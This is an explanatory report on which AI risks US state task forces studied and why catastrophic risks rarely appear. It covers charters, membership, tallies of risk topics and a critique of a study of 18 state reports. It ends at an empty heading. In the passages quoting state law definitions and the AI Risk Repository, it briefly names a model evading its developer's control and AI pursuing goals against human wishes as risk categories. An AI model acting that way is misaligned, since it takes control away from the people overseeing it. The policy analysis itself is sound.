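# Which AI risks US state governments prioritize, and why catastrophic risks rarely appear

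## What is a state AI task force, and what counts as a catastrophic risk?

A state AI task force is a group set up by a US state's legislature or governor to study artificial intelligence and advise the state on what to do about it. Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so most American AI rules come from the states, and task force reports are among the few documents in which state officials explain which benefits and dangers of AI they think matter. Those officials often write about biased software, leaked data, fake images and lost jobs. They seldom write about whether AI could help someone kill a large number of people or escape the control of the company that built it. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have passed laws on dangers on this scale, call them "catastrophic risks".

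### How a state acts on AI

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a study of the reports that 18 states had published, found study committees, working groups and advisory councils as well as task forces, with no formal definition that the states share. This report calls all of them task forces. A statute, resolution or executive order, known here as the charter, creates the group and sets out what its members should study. Wisconsin's governor, for instance, wanted a task force on AI and the workforce. Sometimes legislators give the subject to an existing committee instead.

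Legislatures turn to task forces largely because legislators lack technical expertise and the staff to make up for it. Task force members hold meetings, hear speakers (Connecticut's heard more than 20 over seven meetings) and write a nonbinding report, which may be as short as 5 pages or as long as 100. Vermont's task force, created in 2018, advised against new AI-specific regulations in its 2020 report. The main proposals from Connecticut's task force included a permanent advisory committee.

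For a recommendation to become binding, a legislator has to introduce it as a bill. Committees in one chamber examine the bill and may amend it or decline to advance it. If it advances, the full chamber votes, and if it passes, the other chamber repeats the process (Nebraska has only one chamber). Both chambers must agree on the same text before the bill goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it.

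Colorado is a recent example of the whole sequence. Legislators there regulated AI in 2024, and many people came to think they had gone too far. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that this worry led to a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the changes that became a new law. Vivek's *Summary of Legislation* (2026), written by a member of the legislature's staff, mentions several task forces along the way. The bill itself then took less than two weeks, according to the official record in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in the Senate on May 1. Two Senate committees amended it, and the Senate passed it on May 7 by 34 votes to 1. The House amended it again and passed it two days later, 57 to 6. The Senate accepted the House's amendments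 on May 12, and the governor signed the bill on May 14. It presumably moved so quickly because the task forces had already done much of the bargaining.

A governor can also negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to changes, which they passed as a separate amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

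### The session calendar

Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year. By a count from the National Conference of State Legislatures' (NCSL) *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026), 46 states held a regular session in 2026. Thirty-six had finished by the end of June, and North Carolina finished at the end of July. New Mexico's session lasted 30 days. Nine states ran longer. California's legislature sat until the end of August, Pennsylvania's session was scheduled to close in November, and the other seven legislatures, including those of New York and Illinois, meet throughout the year. California, New York and Illinois are the three states with laws on catastrophic risk, so all three have unusually long sessions.

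Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas held no regular session in 2026 because their legislatures skip even-numbered years. Special sessions deal with particular subjects, and none of those on the calendar, which runs to August 3, concerned AI. They covered subjects such as congressional maps, budgets, a gas pipeline and the herbal drug kratom.

If an AI system causes a public disaster in September, legislators in most states can hold hearings and draft bills, but they usually cannot pass a law until the following year. In Texas the wait may be longer. A stalled bill may also have to start again. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 23 states where a bill can carry over from one year to the next and 27 where its sponsor must reintroduce it (*2027 Legislative Session Dates*). The absence of a law three months after an alarming event is therefore very weak evidence about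 whether a state's legislators cared.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, is the earliest of the three state laws on catastrophic risk. It requires the largest AI developers to plan for such risks and disclose how they manage them. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

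The law applies to developers of "frontier models". A frontier model is a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on broad data, built for general use and adaptable to many different tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The total includes any further training the developer does on an existing model.

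The computation threshold is a proxy for capability, which is much harder to define in a statute. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A count of operations meets the first criterion reasonably well, but it excludes dangerous models trained with less computation. In the bill's opening findings, legislators conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation.

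A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is "a foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
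- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrow. If a chatbot encouraged vulnerable teenagers to harm themselves and more than 50 of them died over several years, the deaths would almost certainly not count, because each is a separate incident and the chatbot's conduct is not on the list. The second item would not cover a criminal who directs a model through each step of a cyberattack, because a human is supervising. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

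The number 50 has no special scientific basis. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly staff analysis for a committee. But the final definition has become the common one. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same three kinds of conduct and the same thresholds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three definitions virtually identical in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

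### "High-risk" AI is a different thing

In many state documents, "high-risk" AI usually means software that helps decide what happens to an individual, rather than the most dangerous systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which Colorado has since replaced, defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a consumer. These decisions covered education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. The harm legislators had in mind was unlawful discrimination.

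The two categories barely overlap. A small program that ranks job applicants is high-risk in this sense, though it could not conceivably cause mass death and took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train. A frontier model that could guide someone through making a pathogen is not high-risk unless someone uses it to help make decisions such as who gets a mortgage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes the concerns of SB 53 from "more immediate risks" such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

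Colorado dropped the term "high-risk" in May 2026. Its new law instead regulates "automated decision making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The term remains in the task force reports. Texas's task force, for example, proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI, and Migineishvili and colleagues found that reports often used the term without defining it. Counting uses of "high-risk" in these reports would not measure concern about catastrophe.

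### A common list of risks

Comparing documents that use words so differently requires a common list. The best-known one is the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at MIT and several other institutions maintain. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they built it: they searched systematically for existing classifications of AI risk, added others that experts recommended, and ended up with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They then sorted these into seven domains:

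- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses and energy use;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The domains divide into 24 subdomains, and one risk can belong to several. The database does not rate how likely or severe any risk is. It includes a risk because someone put it in a classification, so inclusion is not evidence that a state should worry about that risk.

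Three subdomains come closest to catastrophic risk as the states define it. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", in the domain on malicious actors, covers the use of AI to build or deploy weapons, including malware. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers systems that act against the wishes of their designers or users. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers systems with abilities such as deception, weapons development or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, the system's own aims or a malfunction.

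The three subdomains match catastrophic risk only loosely, mostly because they also include lesser harms. None has a minimum number of deaths, so a task force that warned only about cheaper malware would be counted in the first. The counts will therefore tend to overstate how much attention officials pay to catastrophic risk. A count near zero is good evidence that officials neglected it, but a middling count could come entirely from remarks about ordinary hacking.

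### Mentioned, discussed or legislated on

The simplest way to measure what a state prioritizes is to check whether officials mention a risk at all. Migineishvili and colleagues did this for the task force reports, using the March 2025 version of the Repository. They counted only explicit statements of risk, so a warning that individuals' data might leak qualified, but "data privacy is important" did not. One researcher then matched each statement to one or more subdomains, consulting the others where needed. This method makes states easy to compare and picks up even faint signs of concern, but it gives a single clause as much weight as a chapter.

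A second measure is how substantially a report covers a topic. Migineishvili and colleagues gave a topic 0 if a report left it out, 1 if the report mentioned it in passing, and 2 if the report developed it, for example with a whole section, a definition, several examples or recommendations. They made allowances for short reports. Judging what counts as substantial takes more discretion than spotting a mention, so two careful readers may disagree. The researchers scored sectors such as health and education this way, but not the Repository's subdomains, so readers have to go to the passages themselves to judge how deeply a report treats catastrophic risk.

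The third measure is legislation, with bills and laws counted separately. One legislator can introduce a bill, perhaps by copying a template from another state, but a law needs majorities in both chambers and, in most cases, the governor's signature. A law is therefore much better evidence that the state as a whole prioritized a risk. The absence of a law is ambiguous, because legislators may have thought that existing law already covered the problem or that the federal government should handle it, or they may have run out of time before the session ended.

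These measures can give conflicting results for the same state. New York does not appear among the 18 states whose reports Migineishvili and colleagues found, so it has no score for mentions or substance, yet it has one of the three laws on catastrophic risk. Vermont's task force spent two years on AI and then advised against new rules. The measures are also hard to compare because most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, while the first law on catastrophic risk dates from September 2025. Illinois's task force reported in 2024, two years before the state passed its law on catastrophic risk.

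## What were the task forces asked to study?

A governor or legislature usually settles most of what a task force will discuss before it first meets. The charter lists the topics and often reserves seats for particular groups. Members mostly have other jobs and sometimes have less than a year to report, so a task force assigned to review the software that state agencies buy is unlikely to spend a meeting on engineered pathogens. Washington, Texas, Georgia, Alabama, Connecticut and Maine differ in size and party, but none of their charters requires a study of weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over AI or frontier models.

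### How many states have task forces

In December 2024, Maine's governor counted at least 26 other states that had task forces or were developing them (*An Order Establishing the Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, Office of the Governor of Maine, 2024). Dawson, Desouza and colleagues counted 34 states that were studying AI, 24 through a group created for the purpose and 10 through a standing committee (*How different states are approaching AI*, Brookings Institution, August 18, 2025). Migineishvili and colleagues found task forces in 31 states. They do not date their count, but the newest reports they analyzed are from 2025.

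These numbers differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Migineishvili and colleagues included existing committees that took on AI as an extra subject, as did the Brookings team in its larger figure. The Maine figure includes task forces that did not exist yet. MultiState's *States Studying AI*, a tracker with entries mainly from 2023 and 2024, lists Colorado for a task force on facial recognition and Pennsylvania partly for a group of five House Republicans. Another researcher could reasonably leave out both groups.

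Task forces also expire. Alabama's task force dissolved when it submitted its report, and Georgia's committee ended on December 1, 2024, as its charter required. More states have therefore had a task force than have one now.

The number of published reports is uncertain too. Alabama's task force completed its final report in November 2024, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Gov. Ivey establishes board to oversee emerging technology* (2026), but Alabama is not among the 18 states whose reports Migineishvili and colleagues found.

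New York's legislators, who later passed the RAISE Act, also tried in 2023 to create a temporary commission on regulating AI, robotics and automation, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill along with a batch of others for study commissions, MultiState reports.

### Washington's charter

Washington has one of the most detailed charters. The state attorney general requested the bill, the legislature passed it in early 2024 (30 to 19 in the Senate and 68 to 28 in the House), and Governor Jay Inslee, a Democrat, signed it that March. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024) told the task force to examine how both companies and public bodies develop and use AI, and to cover 17 topics:

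- **Discrimination (three topics):** algorithmic discrimination against protected groups, biased or discriminatory outputs, and racial equity.
- **Rights and existing law (four):** current legal protections for privacy, safety, civil rights and intellectual property; civil liberties; protections for a person's voice and likeness, together with AI tools in employment decisions; and civil and criminal remedies.
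- **Rules for using AI (six):** guiding principles, high-risk uses, appropriate uses and limits for governments and companies, training data, transparency, and state guidelines on matters such as human oversight, security testing and accountability.
- **Promotion and education (two):** grants and incentives for innovation, and teaching the public about AI.
- **Further study (two):** a literature review of benefits and risks, and proposals for a permanent committee on emerging technologies.

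Discrimination gets more attention than these headings suggest, because the literature review had to cover racial equity and the work on transparency had to help people identify bias.

Task force members could have interpreted the charter to include catastrophic risk. The task force had to identify high-risk uses, "including those that may negatively affect safety or fundamental rights", and its guidelines had to cover security testing of high-risk systems before public release. Both requirements could apply to a model that helps someone build a weapon. But the charter never defines "high-risk", and nearly all the surrounding text concerns individuals' rights.

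Legislators knew about work on the most capable models but mentioned it only as background in the bill's findings. They noted that seven leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the federal government in July 2023, and that a federal executive order that October directed developers to share safety test results for "certain highly capable models". The legislators may have thought the federal government was already handling the most capable models, but they did not state this in the bill.

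### Five other charters

Texas wrote a much narrower charter. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* (2023), in the version that a Senate committee approved a month before the bill became law, created a council to "study and monitor" AI systems that state agencies develop, use or buy. The study would therefore cover companies that train frontier models only as suppliers to the state. Members had to decide whether the state government needed a code of ethics for AI, and review inventories of the automated systems that agencies use to make or support decisions. Their report had to cover effects on residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, and policies to prevent unfair discrimination and improve workforce knowledge of AI.

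Alabama's Republican governor, Kay Ivey, drew the boundary in nearly the same place. The Office of the Governor of Alabama's *Executive Order No. 738* (2024) confined the task force to generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) in the agencies of the executive branch. It asked for:

- principles for using the technology;
- a governance framework covering data, model development, monitoring and human oversight;
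- training for workers;
- better and more efficient government services.

The order mentions "the role of humans in the oversight and control of AI systems", which refers to employees supervising the tools their agencies use. A keyword search for "control" would wrongly count this as concern about loss of control.

The resulting policy was also limited to the state government's own use of AI. The task force recommended a central body to guide agencies, and Ivey signed a law providing for one in May 2025. She announced its formation in February 2026, two years after the order. Alabama Political Reporter describes the body's job as overseeing new technology across executive-branch agencies.

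Georgia's charter is looser. The Georgia Senate's *SR 476* (2024) lists concerns in its preamble, then directs the committee to study the problems "mentioned above or related thereto". These include lost jobs, misuse, unintended consequences, fraud, bias, discrimination, privacy and the systems that state agencies use. The preamble also says Georgia should be a leader in responsible innovation.

Senators adopted the resolution 52 to 1, but on a consent calendar, a list of measures that they approve together, according to LegiScan's *GA SR476*. The margin is therefore weak evidence of how closely they read it. The state has since chosen narrower subjects. A Senate committee proposed a study of AI and digital currency in the Georgia Senate's *SR 391* (2025), and the full Senate ordered one on film, television and other creative work in its *Senate Resolution 789* (2026).

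Maine's order, from Democratic governor Janet Mills, required the task force to prepare the economy and workforce for AI, protect residents from harmful uses (the order's examples are data privacy, biased datasets and disclosure of AI use), and look for promising uses in public agencies.

Connecticut has written two charters, so we can see how the questions changed. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023) gave a working group four tasks. Two concerned the state government's own use of AI. The other two were to assess the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of nonbinding principles, as a basis for regulating companies, and to recommend any other AI legislation.

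The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) created a new working group with a longer list of topics, many of them about state services, small businesses, a possible technology court, trade secrets and internet access. But the group must also propose legislation to regulate "general-purpose artificial intelligence models", and advise on risk assessments for misuse and on facilities for testing safeguards. Of all the charters, this one comes closest to addressing frontier AI. The act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks and sets no computation threshold, so the term includes frontier models and many weaker ones.

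The same act protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, a much narrower measure than the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) gives a definition of catastrophic risk close to California's. Legislators defined the term but left it out of the working group's tasks.

None of these charters bars members from studying other topics. Alabama's allows "any other recommendations", and Texas's includes any other information the council considers relevant. The Texas council's charge was to study state agencies, but it proposed risk assessments that would also have covered private users of high-risk AI. Members must study the topics a charter lists, and whether they raise others depends on their time and interest.

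### Sixteen recent proposals

A handful of charters could be unrepresentative. Kansas Health Institute (2026), a policy research organization, published a table on February 13, 2026 of 16 proposals to create or change task forces, from 12 states and Guam, with the topics each named for study. Four had become law, six were pending and six had failed. (Virginia's counts as a failure, but legislators folded it into another bill that the governor signed.) Counting the topics listed in the table, along with those in the bills' titles, gives this tally:

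| Topic | Proposals naming it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| State government's own use of AI | 12 |
| Jobs, workforce or job skills | 11 |
| Privacy or personal data | 11 |
| Economic growth, innovation or funding | 8 |
| Bias or discrimination | 6 |
| Transparency or disclosure | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 |
| Students' use of AI in schools | 2 |
| Copyright | 1 |
| AI-generated images | 1 |
| Weapons, loss of control or frontier models | 0 |

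The categories involve some judgment. For example, Illinois and West Virginia named civil liberties but not bias, and counting them under bias would raise that row to eight. Two of New Jersey's three bills are near-identical versions for the two chambers, so counting them once would lower the rows on government use, privacy and bias by one each. Neither change would affect the bottom row.

Guam and Illinois, the only two to mention cybersecurity, come closest to asking about catastrophic risks. Guam lists it as an area of focus alongside workforce impacts and public safety, and Illinois asks its task force to assess "cybersecurity challenges" from generative AI. Either instruction could lead to a discussion of attacks on power grids, or only of fake emails to state employees.

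The tally relies on the institute's summaries, which can omit things. The list of topics for West Virginia, for example, leaves out economic opportunities, which the bill adds, according to its title. The summaries might also have left out a brief mention of weapons in one bill, but they are very unlikely to have left out a major topic.

A more serious limitation is that the proposals, mostly from 2025 with a few from 2024, generally predate California's September 2025 law on catastrophic risk. The tally therefore cannot show whether that law has changed what legislators ask task forces to study. Connecticut's 2026 charter suggests it may have, but that is only one state.

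### Why states wanted task forces

Migineishvili and colleagues sorted the task force goals in the 18 reports into three types. Fifteen reports listed responsible governance, 11 listed economic growth and 10 listed better government operations. A report could have several goals, and the researchers counted only those it stated explicitly as a mission or goal. They did not rank the goals because states tended to combine them.

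Of the topics task forces were asked to study, government operations leads most directly to a particular list of risks. A state buying AI for its agencies wants to know whether the software works, whether it leaks residents' data, and whether it treats applicants for benefits unfairly. These are reasonable questions for a buyer, and almost any task force member can help answer them. The purchase doesn't depend on whether the underlying model could help someone else make a nerve agent. Indiana, for example, studied how its agencies used or were considering AI, and what that meant for residents' rights and interests.

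Some task forces were asked to study economic growth, including jobs, training and investment. Wisconsin created its task force to "understand, adapt, and capitalize on" the changes from generative AI, and Arkansas wanted an "AI-ready workforce". One of the New Jersey bills in the Kansas Health Institute's table would create a task force solely to study funding for AI, including tax incentives. A state with this goal has some reason to see strict rules on developers as a drawback. WABE's *Artificial Intelligence on the minds of Georgia Senate study committee* reports that Georgia's committee met to consider how far to attract AI business and how far to prevent harms such as the loss of jobs and privacy. Senator Max Burns, a Republican, contrasted Georgia with the European Union's regulatory approach and told the committee that "our goal, I hope, would be to support AI".

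Responsible governance, the most common goal, could in principle cover any risk, so it does not explain why catastrophic risks are missing. In practice the states gave it a narrower meaning. Most presented it as a condition for benefiting from AI. Arkansas, for example, expected benefits only "when done safely and correctly". Connecticut meant ethical use of AI by its own government, which is hard to separate from government operations. Oregon's legislators wanted agreed definitions to use in later bills.

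The typology comes from finished reports, so some goals may look neater than the states' original reasons. A governor may set up a task force because AI is in the news and a study is cheap, and that reason would not appear in any report. The Texas and Alabama charters do support the connection between a state's goals and its questions, since both states wanted agencies to use AI better and ordered members to study that.

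### Who takes part

Members and witnesses could raise topics the task force had not been asked to study. New Jersey's task force drew on 35 outside participants, and Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 came from industry (including Microsoft and startups), 11 from academia and 3 from civic groups. Kentucky's task force heard from government officials and from people at Microsoft and Google. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that industry seems to have had the most influence on most task forces, followed by government and academia.

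Charters often reserve seats for industry. Connecticut's 2023 law reserved four of ten voting seats for companies that develop or use AI and their trade associations. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the 2026 version has 16 voting seats, including six for the AI industry or related industries, two for small businesses and two for labor organizations.

Washington reserved three of its task force's 19 seats for advocates for communities vulnerable to algorithmic bias, and required every subcommittee to include such an advocate and someone with industry expertise. It did not require subcommittees to include an advocate on catastrophic risk. The members listed by the Washington State Attorney General's Office include five from Microsoft, Salesforce and trade associations for technology, retail and hospitality.

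The few seats for technical experts were broadly defined. Texas called for one academic who specialized in AI systems, and Maine's technical advisory committee had two places for AI experts. Either state could have appointed someone who studied dangerous capabilities, but neither charter required it. Mississippi's 2025 law, unusually, gave voting seats to the heads of the state's homeland security office and National Guard. Even so, the topics that the Kansas Health Institute lists for the task force include privacy, bias, copyright and liability, but not weapons or attacks.

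The New Jersey numbers support only limited conclusions, because they cover one state and show who had the chance to speak, not what anyone said. An industry majority might steer a task force away from rules that cost companies money, but it would not necessarily keep catastrophic risk out of the discussion, since the leading developers had already discussed the safety of their models with the federal government. Additional civic groups might not have raised catastrophic risk either, if they came to talk about discrimination or workers' rights. The categories are also broad, so "academia" could mean a biosecurity researcher or a professor of education.

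Records of meetings are better evidence, and Washington has published many of its task force's recordings and minutes. The charter named "state security and cybersecurity" as one of eight subjects for subcommittees, but the attorney general's list of meetings from July 2024 to April 2026 shows none for a subcommittee with that name. The public safety subcommittee may have taken over some of that work. Members could evidently add subjects, because the list includes meetings on transportation and on climate and energy, which the charter had not named.

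## Which risks do the task force reports name?

Task force members were free to raise catastrophic risk, and very few did. Of the 18 task forces whose reports Migineishvili and colleagues read, eleven wrote about unfair discrimination, three about cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, two about AI with dangerous capabilities, and none about AI that pursues its own goals. The study has some errors and an unbalanced comparison group, but the gap between discrimination and the catastrophic risks is too wide for either to explain.

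### How the researchers found and read the reports

The researchers searched Google for each state's task force, using up to 64 queries that combined eight terms for a branch of state government (such as "senate" or "governor"), two for AI and four for a committee. They stopped when one of the top ten results led to a task force's website, or to the law or order that created the task force. Then they checked the website for a report. They left out groups that courts had set up.

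A search that stops at the first task force in a state may miss a second one. The sample includes California's 2023 report on generative AI in state government but not its 2025 report on frontier models. Alabama's report is also missing, perhaps because the task force never posted it.

Vermont's report is from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. California, New Mexico and Oklahoma published theirs in 2023, twelve states in 2024, and Arkansas and Colorado in 2025. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), an AI governance paper that draws on many of the same documents, dates Colorado's to February 2025. So almost all the task force views in the study predate California's law on catastrophic risk.

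The reports also differ in scope, and three of them can't be expected to survey AI risks fully. New Mexico's came from a legislative committee that covers science, technology and telecommunications in general. South Dakota's came from a committee that also studied minors' access to the internet, and Oklahoma's is a strategy for using AI in state agencies.

The researchers tested their method on seven reports to decide what to look for. Two or three of them read each report closely and proposed codes, the team agreed on a shared list, and one member applied it to all 18 reports. A single statement of risk could receive more than one code. For example, a sentence about biased training data leading to unequal outcomes went under two AI Risk Repository categories, unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups.

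### Benefits and risks by sector

The 0-to-2 depth scores covered nine sectors, such as health and education, with separate scores for benefits and risks. Across the 18 reports, a sector could score up to 36 points for each. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. Task forces praised AI's benefits for farming, such as better crop yields, but none named a risk there.

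Benefits scored higher than risks in all nine sectors, and a test on the paired scores found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Scores from the same state or sector tend to be similar, which can make such a test overconfident, so the researchers also fitted models that account for this. They found that each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds that a score belonged to a benefit rather than a risk by about 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.11).

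Some of this follows from the assignments, since a task force whose job is to find uses for AI in state agencies will naturally list many uses. Most of the risks in these sectors are harms to a particular person or group, such as a wrong diagnosis, a biased hiring decision, a leaked record or a lost job. In the public safety sector, which covered policing, criminal justice and rehabilitation, the risks were bias and mishandled data. The researchers derived the nine sectors from what the task forces wrote, so a sector for infrastructure or security would probably have appeared if several task forces had written about attacks on power grids or water systems.

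### The comparison with research on AI risk

To see which risks the task forces had left out, the researchers compared the reports with the March 2025 version of the Repository, which held more than 700 risks from 65 documents. For each subdomain, they calculated the share of those documents and the share of task force reports that named it. The table shows 12 of the 24 subdomains, with the study's percentages and the number of reports each percentage implies.

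| Risk subdomain | Task force reports, out of 18 | Task force reports | Research documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11 | 61% | 63% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 9 | 50% | 51% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 9 | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 9 | 50% | 33% |
| Loss or exposure of private information | 8 | 44% | 59% |
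| False or misleading information | 8 | 44% | 37% |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 8 | 44% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 3 | 16% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 16% | 57% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 2 | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 1 | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 0% | 48% |

The task forces and the research documents match closely on discrimination, disinformation and jobs. Task forces discussed unequal performance across groups about three times as often as the documents did, usually blaming biased training data. The task forces also worried more about opaque systems, often because they thought opacity made unfairness harder to detect.

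The last four rows are very different. One of them is loss of human agency, which in the Repository means that people hand decisions over to AI and gradually lose the ability or freedom to make them. This is milder than AI escaping or resisting human control, which the phrase might suggest, yet only one task force raised it.

Comparing the seven broad domains would hide the difference. In the domain on malicious actors and misuse, 61% of the reports and 71% of the research documents named at least one risk, but most of the task forces counted there wrote about fraud, which eight of them named, or about disinformation and surveillance. In the domain on AI safety and failures, 61% of the reports also named at least one risk, mostly the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its decisions.

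Task forces also neglected risks that are not catastrophic. Three named the concentration of power and wealth, which appears in 41% of the research documents. Four named unreliable AI, compared with 56% of the documents, and one named the effects of a race between companies or countries, compared with 19%. A theory that explains only why state officials overlook weapons and rogue AI is therefore incomplete. The risks that most task forces named tend to have a victim whom a legislator can picture, such as a rejected job applicant or a candidate in a fake video.

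Migineishvili and colleagues had no obvious stake in finding that states neglect catastrophe, so their finding deserves less suspicion than it would from researchers who set out to prove it. They study human-computer interaction, several specialize in AI ethics, and one works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organization. They described the missing catastrophic risks as scenarios with low likelihood and high risk, and spent most of their discussion on other omissions, namely concentrated power, the devaluation of human work, and AI's energy consumption.

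### Errors and weak points

The study gives the share of reports naming mass harm as 13% in its text and 16% in its table. With 18 reports, 13% is impossible, since two reports make 11% and three make 16.7%. The study mostly cuts off decimals instead of rounding, so 16% fits three reports and is probably correct. The 13% may be left over from an earlier draft.

The other slip concerns Arkansas, which the researchers abbreviate as "AK", the postal code for Alaska. They twice credit Alaska with recommendations, but their map caption lists Alaska as having no task force, so the recommendations must be Arkansas's. This doesn't affect any of the counts.

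A more serious concern is that only one researcher matched the risks to the subdomains, and the paper has no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. With so few reports, changing one decision moves a percentage by almost six points. But the researcher would have had to overlook mass harm in seven reports, and AI pursuing its own goals in nine, for these risks to be as common as they are in the research documents. That many oversights are hard to believe, because a paragraph about weapons or rogue AI would stand out in a document about procurement and job training.

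The researchers also used a lenient cutoff for significance. They described it as 90% confidence, which is right only when testing for a difference in one direction. For differences in either direction it is 80%, and with 24 subdomains a few would pass by chance. The two biggest gaps remain significant under a stricter exact test on the underlying counts. If task forces and researchers were equally likely to write about mass harm, a split as uneven as 3 of 18 against roughly 37 of 65 would occur less than 1% of the time. For AI pursuing its own goals, a split as uneven as the one observed would occur less than 0.1% of the time. But the gap on dangerous capabilities (2 of 18 against roughly 16 of 65) could easily be chance.

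The weakest part of the design is the comparison group, as the researchers acknowledged. Slattery and colleagues built the Repository from documents written to classify AI risks. Such documents will name more risks of every kind than reports that also have to cover tax incentives and school curricula, so some of the gap comes from the documents' different purposes.

The study's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference length and purpose explain. They imply that the average research document named about eight and a half subdomains and the average task force report about six. If the task forces had named as many subdomains as they did, but in the same proportions as the research documents, about seven of the 18 would have named mass harm and about six would have named AI pursuing its own goals. In fact, three named mass harm and none named AI pursuing its own goals.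 The three subdomains closest to catastrophic risk account for about 15% of all mentions in the research documents, but just under 5% in the reports (5 of 109). So length and purpose explain a fair amount of the difference, but probably less than half.

People who catalogue AI risks may well overweight dramatic ones, so the research documents do not set a standard for what states should worry about. But the task forces cannot be excused on the grounds that nobody had written about the subject. By March 2025, more than half of the documents found in a careful search for risk classifications covered it.

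### What the task forces wrote about mass harm

One statement can count toward several subdomains, so the two task forces that raised dangerous capabilities may be among the three that raised mass harm. Between three and five states therefore raised at least one of these risks, but Migineishvili and colleagues do not identify them.

California's report very probably names a catastrophic risk. A news story, *California Published First Report on Generative AI Risks, Potential Use Cases* (Wood, 2023), lists "the potential for creating dangerous weapons" among the risks that state officials explored, along with threats to privacy and security. The State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) focuses on the government's own use of AI, starting with possible uses and then turning to risks, including how to recognize a high-risk use. Wood reports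 that the state's next steps toward adopting generative AI were training materials, partnerships with institutions and testing.

Illinois passed a law on catastrophic risk after its task force had been silent on the subject, so such silence can be a poor predictor of later legislation. The Illinois Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force spent six months on generative AI before publishing its *Report of the Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force* (2024). The state technology department's summary, Illinois DoIT's *State Task Force Releases Landmark Report on the Effects of Generative AI* (2025), lists the subjects as civil rights, education, labor, consumer protections and the environment. At the launch, the co-chairs, both legislators, called for rules to protect workers, civil rights and the environment.

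The Illinois members did recommend risk assessments before an AI system is used and regularly afterwards, which could in principle cover a model's ability to help with weapons. Georgia's committee and New Jersey's task force wanted a human to stay involved when AI makes or supports decisions, and Oregon's wanted a framework for deciding which uses require one. Having a person check each decision is a sensible safeguard against wrongly denied benefits, but it does nothing about a stranger who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because the person making the request is the source of the danger.

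Migineishvili and colleagues found the recommendations generally vague. Arkansas's members proposed to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI", and Georgia's urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law without saying which laws. The recommendations would have given a legislator little to start from, whether for a bill about weapons or one about fraud. The most common proposal was to teach people more about AI.

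When task forces did convey urgency, it was about adopting AI. New Jersey's task force argued that agencies should not wait until they understood generative AI better, because waiting would only make it harder to adopt. Vermont's wanted immediate investment to keep the state at the front of a technological revolution. The task forces rarely discussed slowing AI down or refusing it for some purposes.

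### Washington's three reports

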